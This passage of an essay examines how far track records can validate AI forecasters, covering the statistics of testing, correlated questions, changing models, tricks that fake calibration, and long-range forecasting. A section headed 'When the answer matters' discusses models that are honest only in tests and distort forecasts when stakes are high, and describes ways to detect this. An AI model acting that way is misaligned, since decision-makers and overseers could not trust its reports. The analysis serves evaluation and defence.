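| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 230 years |
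| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 230,000 years |

The last column uses the pace at which ForecastBench releases questions. It treats every question as an independent trial, which is far too generous.

The bound means that a model with a higher failure rate than claimed would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test without a failure, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that the model has a 95% chance of being good enough, because if most tested models are bad, many of those that pass may be bad too.

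Good models can also fail the test. A model that fails once in 10,000 trials is ten times better than the 1-in-1,000 claim requires, but still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials. A single failure raises the number of trials needed from about 3/p to about 4.7/p, where p is the claimed failure rate.

A track record can reveal little about rare disasters. If a model gives each of 100 dams a 0.1% chance of overflowing and none overflows, the rule gives an upper bound of 3% on the true rate, so the operators still can't tell whether the chance is 0.1% or 1%.

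### Why testing alone cannot establish very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem with the software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that barely met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

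Very low failure rates take too long to measure by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

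Finding and fixing faults during testing improves reliability less and less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one military-style command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can show that it did not.

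A Bayesian calculation leads to the same difficulty. It starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each failure rate λ was before the test, and updates it with the results. Suppose an observer begins by treating every value of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, the updated density is t₀e^(−λt₀), and the chance of surviving another t hours is

∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

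When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. For that chance to be 99%, it must first run 99,000 hours without a failure.

Few observers start out so ignorant, but a more informed prior needs its own justification. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has even odds of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance of its lasting that long at 46% before the test began.

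Eighteen years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found their basic message still valid. They said they had never set a fixed numerical limit, although others often cited them for one. The dependability anyone can demonstrate varies with the system and the evidence that can be collected about it. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt was then whether the simulator and the program that judged the answers were correct. Backtests of AI forecasters have a similar weakness, since a computer can run thousands of them overnight but leakage may invalidate them all.

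They wrote that combining tests with other evidence supports stronger claims, but these often still fall several orders of magnitude short of what an application needs. The main change they would have made was to say more about confidence. A claim such as "this system fails less than once in 10,000 demands" needs a stated probability that it is true, to account for doubts about the evidence and assumptions.

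### Correlated questions

Forecasters can't draw their test cases at random, as software testers often can, because questions asked in the same season share causes. Inflation, interest rates and an election result in one country may all depend on the same oil price, and a polling error in one US state usually appears in its neighbours.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, give a formula for the cost. Suppose T independent clusters each contain N questions, and the forecaster's results on any two questions in a cluster have correlation ρ. If the result on one question has variance σ², the variance of the forecaster's average is

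σ²(1 − ρ) / (NT) + σ²ρ / T.

If 300 questions fall into 30 clusters of 10, with a correlation of 0.3 within each cluster, the variance of the forecaster's average score is σ² × (0.7/300 + 0.3/30), or σ²/81. The 300 questions are as informative about that average as 81 independent ones, and the margin of error is almost twice what it would be if all 300 were independent.

More questions about the same events help only slightly. Doubling each cluster to 20 questions raises the effective number from 81 to 90, and larger clusters can't raise it above 100, because the second term of the formula doesn't depend on N. Adding ten clusters of 10 questions instead raises it to 108. Organisers who want an informative tournament should therefore look for unrelated subjects before writing more questions on existing ones.

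Presidential elections are an extreme case. Grimmer and colleagues calculate that a forecaster who calls 75% of them correctly needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin. State results help, but much less than one might expect from their number. In a simulation that assumed FiveThirtyEight's 2020 forecast was correct, reliably distinguishing it from three rival 2020 forecasts still took 68 to 88 years using state-level Brier scores, and from 176 to more than 4,000 years using errors in the electoral vote. Those figures assume that the nature of elections doesn't change. A tournament with questions on many subjects provides evidence faster, though organisers rarely publish an effective sample size.

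Clustering matters even more when the shared cause is a rare shock. For example, a season might have 300 questions, 60 of which will resolve "yes" if a certain war breaks out and "no" otherwise. The true chance of war is 10%. Forecaster A says 10% on all 60 questions, forecaster B says 2%, and they give the same forecasts on the other 240.

| | Chance | Contribution of the 60 questions to A's average Brier score | Same for B |
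|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 90% | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| War | 10% | 0.162 | 0.192 |

A's forecasts are better, but B finishes ahead in nine seasons out of ten. If each of the 60 questions had been about a separate, unrelated event with a 10% chance, A would have finished ahead 86% of the time. A war also adds 0.16 to A's average score, several times the gap between most of the leading forecasters, so A's scores in calm and violent years are hardly comparable. A pandemic would have the same effect on a season with many questions about travel, trade and hospital beds.

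Paleka, Goel and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that such clusters also reward a forecaster who gambles on one outcome. Even among honest forecasters, one season is weak evidence of who is better prepared for a shock. Stronger evidence requires a record that covers many separate shocks, and most tournaments are too young to have had many.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) proposes a broader statistical model that allows for dependence between tests, then takes the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with the evidence. A simpler precaution for forecasts is to count clusters of related questions instead of individual forecasts. If the questions in a cluster tend to fail together, 300 correct forecasts in 30 clusters amount to 30 successful trials, and the upper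 bound on the failure rate is about 10%, not 1%.

### When the model changes every few months

The rule of three applies only if every trial tested the same system. AI developers replace their models often, so a record that took two years to build may cover four models, three of which are no longer in use.

The strictest rule is to restart the count with each version. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, counts a past record only if it comes from an identical system in identical use. If each version of a model answers 1,000 independent questions before its developer replaces it, the answers can't show that any version has a failure rate below about 3 in 1,000. Salako and colleagues think the rule discards useful evidence, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability,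 although they can.

A second approach is to pool the versions and give the older ones less weight. An assessor might count each trial of the previous version as half a trial, each trial of the one before as a quarter, and so on. With 1,000 clean trials per version, the total approaches 2,000, which supports a bound of 1.5 in 1,000. If each version instead counted nine-tenths as much as the one after it, the total would approach 10,000 and the bound would be 0.3 in 1,000. The assessor cannot tell from the record alone which discount is right.

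Zhao and colleagues derive the discount from a belief that the assessor has to state and defend: how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. Their example is a self-driving car whose makers want to show, with 95% confidence, that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers do. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to make the case under their assumptions. The new version then needs:

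| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from scratch, partly because the assessors were already 90% confident that the old version's designers had met a much stricter safety goal. They know the new version only by comparison with the old. The method also assumes the worst about the remaining 20%, which is that the old version is nearly perfect and the new one just misses the target. The old version's clean record fits that possibility very well, so only miles driven by the new version can provide evidence against it.

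An assessor might instead use what the old record showed about the old version as the starting point for the new one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves that this can be too optimistic even if the new version is certain to be better. Suppose the old version had a 90% chance of being flawless and a 10% chance of a fault that makes it fail one time in ten. A hundred trials without a failure would almost rule out that fault. In the new version, any such fault causes a failure only one time in a hundred, so a version with the fault would still pass 100 trials 37% of the time. After the same clean test, the new version's expected failure rate is over a thousand times higher than an assessor would calculate from the old version's prior.

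The third approach is to certify the process that produces the models. If n successive versions have all met a standard, and the assessor started with no opinion about the process, the chance that the next version will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight good versions give a 90% chance. A 99% chance requires 98 good versions, or more than 24 years of releases at four a year. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this formula optimistic, because it treats each new product as a random draw from the same process, and a new design may differ from the earlier ones in some way that matters. The FDA's change control plans for medical software also rely partly on process.

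Discounted pooling seems the most sensible of the three for estimating average accuracy. A developer can check the discount by running the old and new versions on the same live questions for a season, which would expose a large drop in accuracy. But a season is much too short to show whether the new version has a rare and dangerous fault that the old one lacked. A claim about rare failures requires either a long record for the version in use or strong evidence from other sources.

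### How far other evidence can reduce the number

Nobody judges a model by its record alone. Engineers may know why a system works, or have a second system that would catch its mistakes. Zhao and colleagues' method makes it possible to calculate how many trials such knowledge replaces. Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before any trials, that the system meets a goal far stricter than the claim. In the worst case consistent with that belief, a 95% confident claim of a failure rate below p takes about

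n = ln(19(1 − θ) / θ) / p

clean trials. (The 19 is 95% divided by 5%.)

| Confidence before testing | Clean trials to claim less than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,100 |
| 50% | 2,900 |
| 90% | 750 |
| 95% | 0 |

Someone who starts with 50% confidence that a system meets the target needs almost as many trials as the rule of three requires. Starting at 90% reduces the number of trials to a quarter, or from 275 million miles to 69 million in the self-driving example. At 95% no trials are necessary, but the claim then rests entirely on the earlier evidence. The reduction also depends on the trials having no failures. In an example with 43 deaths, the same method required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the standard alternatives.

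An assessor therefore needs a good reason for starting at 90%. For a car, the reason might be a simple backup that stops the vehicle and that engineers can verify without any machine learning. For weather forecasting and protein structure prediction, it might be the known physics. Forecasters of world events have no equivalent, so they must rely much more on their track records.

A developer's history can also help. *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety* (Strigini and Fenton, 1996) illustrates this with software that must fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Passing 10,000 tests without a failure cuts the risk that the software misses this target from 21% to 5% if its development process was mediocre, and from 5% to 1% if the process was better.

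Using independent methods could greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If two forecasting systems each miss one flood in 1,000, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same flood only once in a million. Assessors could support that figure with about 3,000 trials of each system without a miss, instead of 3 million trials of the pair. But if the second system misses a tenth of the floods that the first one misses, both will miss one flood in 10,000, which is a hundred times as many.

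Butler and Finelli object that nobody can confirm the independence without testing the pair for about as long as the shortcut was supposed to save. They also cite Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. AI systems built on the same model or trained on the same data probably share even more of their errors, as many CASP entrants do through AlphaFold. A physics-based weather model and an AI model are a better pair, though both may start from the same inaccurate estimate of current atmospheric conditions.

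Designers can also avoid needing such a reliable prediction. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had to fail less than once in 10 million demands, but the requirement for its software-based primary system was only one failure in 1,000. Other parts of the plant had to provide the rest of the protection. Testers can check a claim of one failure in 1,000 with about 3,000 failure-free trials.

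## Whether a forecaster can pass without knowing

If someone could pass the trials without predicting anything, a clean record of 3,000 trials would not show that a model rarely fails. Since the 1990s, economists and statisticians have studied whether forecasters can pass a long test while knowing nothing about what they forecast, such as rain. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys this work. An ignorant forecaster can always become calibrated, and can pass many stricter tests too. The most practical defence is to compare forecasters with one another.

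### Calibration without knowledge

Suppose a tester checks only whether the average forecast matches the share of rainy days. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a rule that passes this test. The forecaster predicts a 100% chance of rain whenever past forecasts have been too low on average, 0% whenever they have been too high, and 50% otherwise.

Calibration is harder to fake, because the forecasts must match the frequencies at each stated probability separately. No fixed rule can be calibrated on every sequence of weather, since it could happen to rain on every day with a forecast below 50% and stay dry on all the others. But Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can become calibrated on any sequence. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that many editors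 rejected the paper without review, saying that the result "cannot be true", and that it took seven years to appear.

Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, describe the simplest known method. The forecaster uses only round numbers, such as 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, and keeps a running gap for each:

G(x) = r(x) − x·n(x)

Here n(x) is the number of days with forecast x, and r(x) is the number of those days when it rained. A positive gap means it rained more often than the forecasts implied.

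If any forecast has a gap of zero, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise the forecaster finds two neighbouring forecasts, the lower with a positive gap and the higher with a negative one. Such a pair must exist, because the gap at 0% can't be negative and the gap at 100% can't be positive. The forecaster then picks one of the two at random, favouring the one with the gap closer to zero.

Suppose a forecaster has said 30% on 20 days, of which 9 were rainy, and 40% on another 20, of which 7 were rainy. The gaps between the actual and predicted numbers of rainy days are 9 − 6 = 3 and 7 − 8 = −1, and their squares add up to 10. The forecaster now chooses at random, saying 30% with probability 1/4 and 40% with probability 3/4, in inverse proportion to the sizes of the gaps. Rain would widen the gap at 30% if the forecaster said 30%, but narrow the gap at 40% if the forecaster said 40%. A dry day would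 do the reverse. On average, the sum of squares rises by only 0.54 if it rains and 0.29 if it doesn't. If the forecaster had simply said 30%, rain would have raised the sum by 4.69. If the possible forecasts are spaced closely enough, the gaps end up small compared with the number of days.

Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", because the forecaster repairs the past record rather than predicting tomorrow. They add that the good calibration of election forecasters and betting markets is therefore unsurprising, though they don't suggest that anyone is hedging on purpose. Hart proves that N³ days of faking are enough to guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/N, which means 1,000 days for an error of 10 percentage points and a million days for 1 point. Those figures allow for weather chosen to defeat the forecaster, so ordinary weather should take less time.

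### Informativeness is harder to fake

A forecaster who hedges in this way may be no more informative than forecaster A, who said 30% every day. The Brier score depends on informativeness as well as calibration. No trick can guarantee a low score, because nobody can expect to score below 0.25 if each day's weather is like a fair coin toss. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that testers should judge expertise by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

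They also show that an outsider can correct an expert's miscalibration, like forecaster C's, without waiting for the full record. The outsider replaces each of the expert's forecasts with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run, this improves on the expert's Brier score by at least the expert's miscalibration penalty, even if the weather keeps changing. The outsider doesn't need to know any meteorology, because the expert's forecasts already sort the days into similar groups. Calibration is still useful, because it lets users take a forecast at face value, but it is poor evidence that the forecaster knows anything.

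Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that a forecaster who is calibrated under the Brier score is also calibrated under every other proper score with bounded penalties. But which of two forecasters is more informative can depend on the score. They construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom is at least as informative as the other under the Brier score but less informative under another standard score.

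### The general impossibility result

The best achievable Brier score depends on how predictable the events are, so the score does not show whether a forecaster is a true expert. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) makes this point about proper scores in general, which are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate one alone. A tester with only one forecaster might look for a better pass-or-fail test.

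*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) proves that a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the process being forecast can pass with high probability if the test meets three conditions. First, a true expert, who reports the actual probability each day, must pass with high probability, say 95%. Second, this must hold for every process that could generate the outcomes. Third, the tester may use only the forecasts made and the outcomes that followed. The ignorant forecaster can then also pass with a probability of about 95%, whatever the outcomes are.

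Each condition seems reasonable. A tester who rejects true experts loses the forecasts they were looking for. Most forecasters give only a forecast for each day as it comes, and don't say what they would predict for Friday if Wednesday and Thursday turned out dry. A tester who already knew what kind of process produced the outcomes might have little need for an expert.

Collecting more data doesn't stop a forecaster from passing without knowledge. Sandroni's proof covers tests of a fixed length. Olszewski and Sandroni extended it to tests with no deadline, provided any rejection comes after a finite time. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, extended it to infinitely long records, except for tests too irregular to use in practice. Keeping the test secret doesn't help either, according to Foster and Vohra, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture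 of known ones, and the result also applies to the mixture.

### Why the proof is a game

The test can be treated as a game between the forecaster and an imaginary opponent, whom game theorists call Nature. The tester sets the rules, Nature chooses the outcomes, and the forecaster wins by passing the test. Suppose Nature had to reveal its plan first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could then report each day's true probability, as a true expert does, and by the tester's first condition would win 95% of the time.

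In reality, the forecaster has to commit to a strategy without seeing Nature's plan. This would normally be a great handicap, because a strategy that wins against one plan may lose against another. But in 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which implies that the order of moves in such a game makes no difference if the game is finite and both players may randomise. If the forecaster has a reply to each plan that wins 95% of the time, then a single random strategy wins at least 95% of the time against every plan. The tester guarantees that this strategy exists by promising to pass every true expert.

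The proof doesn't specify the strategy. Pomatto (2019), in *Testable Forecasts*, gives a simple test for which such a strategy is easy to find. Suppose a baseline gives a 50% chance of rain on each of ten days, so that each of the 1,024 possible sequences of rainy and dry days has a probability of 1/1,024. A forecaster passes if they gave the actual sequence a higher probability than the baseline did. An ignorant forecaster can pick one sequence at random, give it zero probability, and give each of the others 1/1,023. They then fail only if the weather follows the chosen sequence, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

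This test breaks the first condition, because a true expert fails it when the baseline is correct. The trick resembles one that Foster and Vohra describe in finance, where fund managers can use derivatives to look good for long periods while hiding the risk of a large loss. The ignorant forecaster likewise beats the baseline almost always, but by a tiny margin, and in the rare case of a loss had given zero probability to what happened. Beating a baseline therefore proves little unless the margin is substantial and someone has checked the forecasts of unlikely events.

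### Comparing forecasters

The result no longer holds when a tester can compare an ignorant forecaster with an informed one. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a cross-calibration test, which groups days by the combination of forecasts they received and checks each forecaster's calibration within each group. If one forecaster says 40% and another says 30% on the same days, it can't rain on both 40% and 30% of those days, so at least one of them must fail if they disagree this way often enough.

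Forecasters A and B were both perfectly calibrated, but only B passes this test. It rained on 6 (10%) of the 60 days when A forecast a 30% chance of rain and B forecast 10%.

Feinberg and Stewart prove that a true expert passes whatever the other forecasters do. If a true expert takes part, an ignorant forecaster fails for all but a topologically small set of processes. Smallness in this sense doesn't translate into a probability. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that when one of two forecasters is informed, a simple test can identify the informed one within a fixed time, as reliably as the tester likes and without assumptions about the process.

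Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why it helps to compare a forecaster with an informed rival. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a year will be very wet or very dry. An ignorant forecaster who predicts the average of the two gives the correct probability for the whole process, including the coin toss, so a test that must pass true experts has to accept that forecast. A rival who knows which kind of year it is will make much better forecasts, which reveals that the first forecaster was uninformed.

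This defence depends on at least one forecaster being informed. Foster and Vohra report a proof that if none is, each can still pass a comparative test, whatever the outcomes. The forecasters must also commit to their answers before seeing one another's, or an uninformed forecaster can copy an informed one, as some models on ForecastBench copied the market price.

In a contest with many entrants, a bot can also win without any forecasting skill. Suppose a contest has ten yes-or-no questions, and a developer enters 1,024 bots, one for each possible combination of answers. One bot will get a perfect Brier score, although none of them uses any information about the questions. Organisers can guard against this by judging the winner on questions that weren't used to choose it, as Metaculus did with its team of ten bots, and by publishing the results of every bot a developer entered.

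### Prior beliefs, full theories and computing power

A lone forecaster can be tested if the test is allowed to fail some true experts. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) describes a tester who starts with beliefs about the process, updates them as outcomes arrive, and makes forecasts too. To pass, the forecaster must in the long run give the actual outcomes more probability than the tester did. The forecaster's forecasts must also keep differing from the tester's, so that the sum of the squared differences grows without limit. Under the tester's own beliefs, an ignorant forecaster has no chance of passing. A true expert fails only if the tester would have learned the right probabilities quickly anyway, and so had little need for the expert.

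If the test did not require forecasters to keep differing from the tester, an ignorant one could gamble until slightly ahead and then copy the tester forever. The same could happen in contests that measure entrants against a market price, because an entrant who is ahead cannot fall behind by copying the price. A buyer should therefore look only at the forecasts that differed clearly from the price, and check whether they beat it late in the record as well as early.

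Other assumptions about the process may not be enough. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, consider a tester who knows that the order of outcomes carries no information, as with repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias. Even with this strong assumption, an ignorant forecaster can pass any finite test that true experts pass.

Testers can also ask for more than daily forecasts, by requiring forecasters to state at the outset what they would predict after every possible course of events. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, use this requirement to construct a test that nobody can pass in ignorance. No human could meet it, but a developer can freeze an AI model so that a tester can ask it for forecasts after hypothetical events. The theory doesn't include a practical procedure, though, and some tests of this kind may take extremely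 long to expose an ignorant forecaster.

A forecaster who knows nothing may also lack the computing power to pass. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a test that runs quickly but that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which is computationally very hard. The test treats the outcomes as an encoded number followed by its factors, and it fails any forecaster who gave the correct factors a low probability. But Fortnow and Vohra designed this test for the proof, and the calculations needed to fake calibration are simple enough to do by hand.

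### When the answer matters

A forecaster may also know the right answer and not give it. Suppose an AI model reports accurate probabilities in every test but a misleading one when a large decision depends on it. The dam operators described earlier should lower the water if the chance of an overflow is 1%. That is the true chance, but the model reports 0.1%, so they do nothing. There is still a 99% chance that no overflow follows and the forecast looks right.

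Past accuracy can't rule out that a model is honest only in tests, because a model that is honest everywhere would produce the same record. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is inaccurate, a 49% chance that it is accurate and always honest, and a 1% chance that it is accurate but honest only in tests. A long and successful record eliminates the first possibility and doubles the probability of the other two, to 98% and 2%. Their ratio stays at 49 to 1 however long the test runs.

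A model could behave this way without anything like a human motive. Training might have made its answers depend on cues that accompany real decisions but not test questions, such as signs of which answer the user hopes for. Proper scoring rules don't prevent this, because they reward honesty only when the score is the forecaster's only incentive. The Brier score barely penalises understating the risk at the dam, so even a slight incentive to influence the decision could outweigh the penalty.

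Recent experiments show that leading language models can often tell tests from ordinary use and sometimes behave differently when they recognize a test. Misleading forecasts in important cases are therefore a realistic concern, but the experiments don't show how common such forecasts are.

One reply is to make test questions indistinguishable from real ones. If 99 test questions look exactly like the one that matters, a model can't pick out that one and distort its answer. Silent trials in hospitals come close to this, because the model receives the same live data whether or not a doctor will see its output. Test questions are harder to disguise as government decisions, which come with documents, deadlines and follow-up questions that tournament questions lack.

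Imperfect disguises also help, but less. Suppose a model mistakes 10 of the 99 test questions for real decisions and says 10% instead of 30% on each. About three of the ten events will happen, when the forecasts implied one. But three or more would happen 7% of the time even if 10% were right for each event, and the assessor doesn't know which ten questions to examine. It is quicker to ask the model the same question twice, changing only the apparent stakes. If its answer drops from 1% to 0.1% when the dam operators seem to be asking, they can tell that something is wrong without waiting for a flood. But a model that recognises both versions as tests would still pass.

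Decision-makers can also consult forecasters built separately by different developers. If one model gives a probability of 0.1% and another gives 1%, the decision-makers at least know to investigate before they act, even if both models have excellent records. Agreement is less reassuring when the models share training data or an underlying model, because they may react to the same cues.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings for signs that it has recognized a prompt as a test, and check whether its forecasts change when they suppress that recognition. They can look for signs that it has computed one probability and reported another. This evidence doesn't depend on the track record, but the methods are imperfect. Researchers can test a method on models they have trained to mislead. If it catches 80% of those and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the assessor's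 2% to about 0.4%. The true figure may be higher, because planted distortions are probably easier to find than accidental ones.

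## Long-range, one-off and conditional forecasts

The best AI systems forecast about as well as professionals on questions that resolve within a few months. But governments also face questions such as whether an international treaty limiting AI would make a catastrophe before 2100 less likely. The answer may not be known for decades, which is too late to help anyone choose a forecaster. Such a treaty has no close precedent, so nobody can look up how often similar ones work. And once governments have adopted or rejected the treaty, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

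Old long-range forecasts are of limited help. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed them for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2019 and found that many are too vague to score, others are hard to check, and few came with a stated probability. The newer record of AI forecasts hardly covers the long range. In early 2026, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* noted that the questions resolved so far were mostly short-range and rich in data.

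### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

A rare exception is a set of forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that became fully scorable in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions.

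Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034 on the nuclear questions, against 0.057 for the other participants. Their error grew only from about 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25 years. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage on the border questions, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for everyone else. Errors on those questions grew about two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast.

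Long-range forecasting is not always hopeless, and the specialists who did better at five years also did better at 25. But their advantage was confined to one subject, nuclear proliferation, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues had chosen questions about things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance. They concede that the questions were easy and the period was calm.

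The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The proliferation specialists said 11% on average and the others 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of no use in 25 years. A single outcome can't show whether the specialists were right about the risk or lucky.

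### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to study whether people who forecast the near future accurately agree about the distant future. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast near-term events and the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and tried to change each other's minds.

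Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%.

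Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much progress on green technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change, so expecting less change usually makes forecasts more accurate.

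The participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The most accurate forecasters were on both sides of the argument about existential risk, so siding with them wouldn't settle it. Nobody knows yet who is right about 2100, so this result doesn't prove that short-range skill is useless for long-range forecasts. An accuracy score based on 38 questions is also noisy, which would weaken any correlation.

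### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

AI has continued to advance faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened:

| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
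| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, again above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
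| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

The ranking is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. Todd chose which forecasts to score, and most of the misses have the same cause, so they count as closer to one error than five. Company leaders also have a commercial reason to predict fast progress whether or not they expect it, and their forecasts would have done badly if progress had slowed. But superforecasters made the same error in the 2022 persuasion tournament, so the problem is not confined to one period of bad luck.

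Todd says the recent errors happened because progress sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd's own forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is a sensible approach when the evidence is unclear, but the forecasts were still wrong by a wide margin.

A good general record shows that a forecaster knows how to use past patterns, but that may not help much in a field where the patterns have just changed. Anyone who wants a forecast about AI should therefore look for a record on AI and check whether the errors run in one direction. If a forecaster always underestimates the speed of AI progress, readers can correct for that as long as the pace holds. But the same correction may not apply to related questions. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and adjusting those forecasts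 upwards would have made them worse.

### A treaty with a 1% or 2% chance

In July 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centre activity. FutureSearch's system estimated the probability at 1% and Preseen's at 2.2%. Alexander's movement had recently committed much of its money and energy to getting such a treaty. He decided that this was not the kind of question AI forecasters are likely to answer well, but admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject them the first time they challenged his worldview.

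The objection is a good reason to consider the forecast less informative, but not to think it is too low. Nobody has tested these systems on unprecedented treaties, and AI experts have beaten superforecasters at predicting AI. But the tendency to underestimate AI progress could bias the forecast in either direction, because a treaty depends on how governments respond. Faster progress might frighten them into signing one, or it might make each more determined to win.

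One test of whether an objection is principled or an excuse is whether the person also raises it against forecasts they don't mind. In the same article, Alexander asked both systems whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040, which was also a long-range question with no close precedent. They estimated 7% and 8.8%, a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%, and Alexander found the agreement encouraging.

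Even a forecast of doubtful reliability should usually change a person's mind a little. Suppose a supporter of the treaty had put its chance at 20% and thinks it equally likely that the AI forecasters know something about the subject or nothing. The supporter would accept 2% in the first case and stay at 20% in the second, so the new estimate should be the average, 11%. To stay at 20%, the supporter would have to be sure that the forecasts contain no information, which is a much stronger claim than saying that nobody has tested them.

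A low probability isn't necessarily a reason to give up either. If the campaign would raise the chance of a treaty from 1% to 2%, and the treaty would prevent a disaster, the money could be well spent, but it would be wasted if the chance were 2% with or without the campaign. The campaigners therefore need a forecast of how much the campaign would change the chance of a treaty, and neither system was asked for one.

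### Forecasting the effects of a choice

A conditional forecast is a prediction of what would happen if a given choice were made. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions, and they were preparing a better test.

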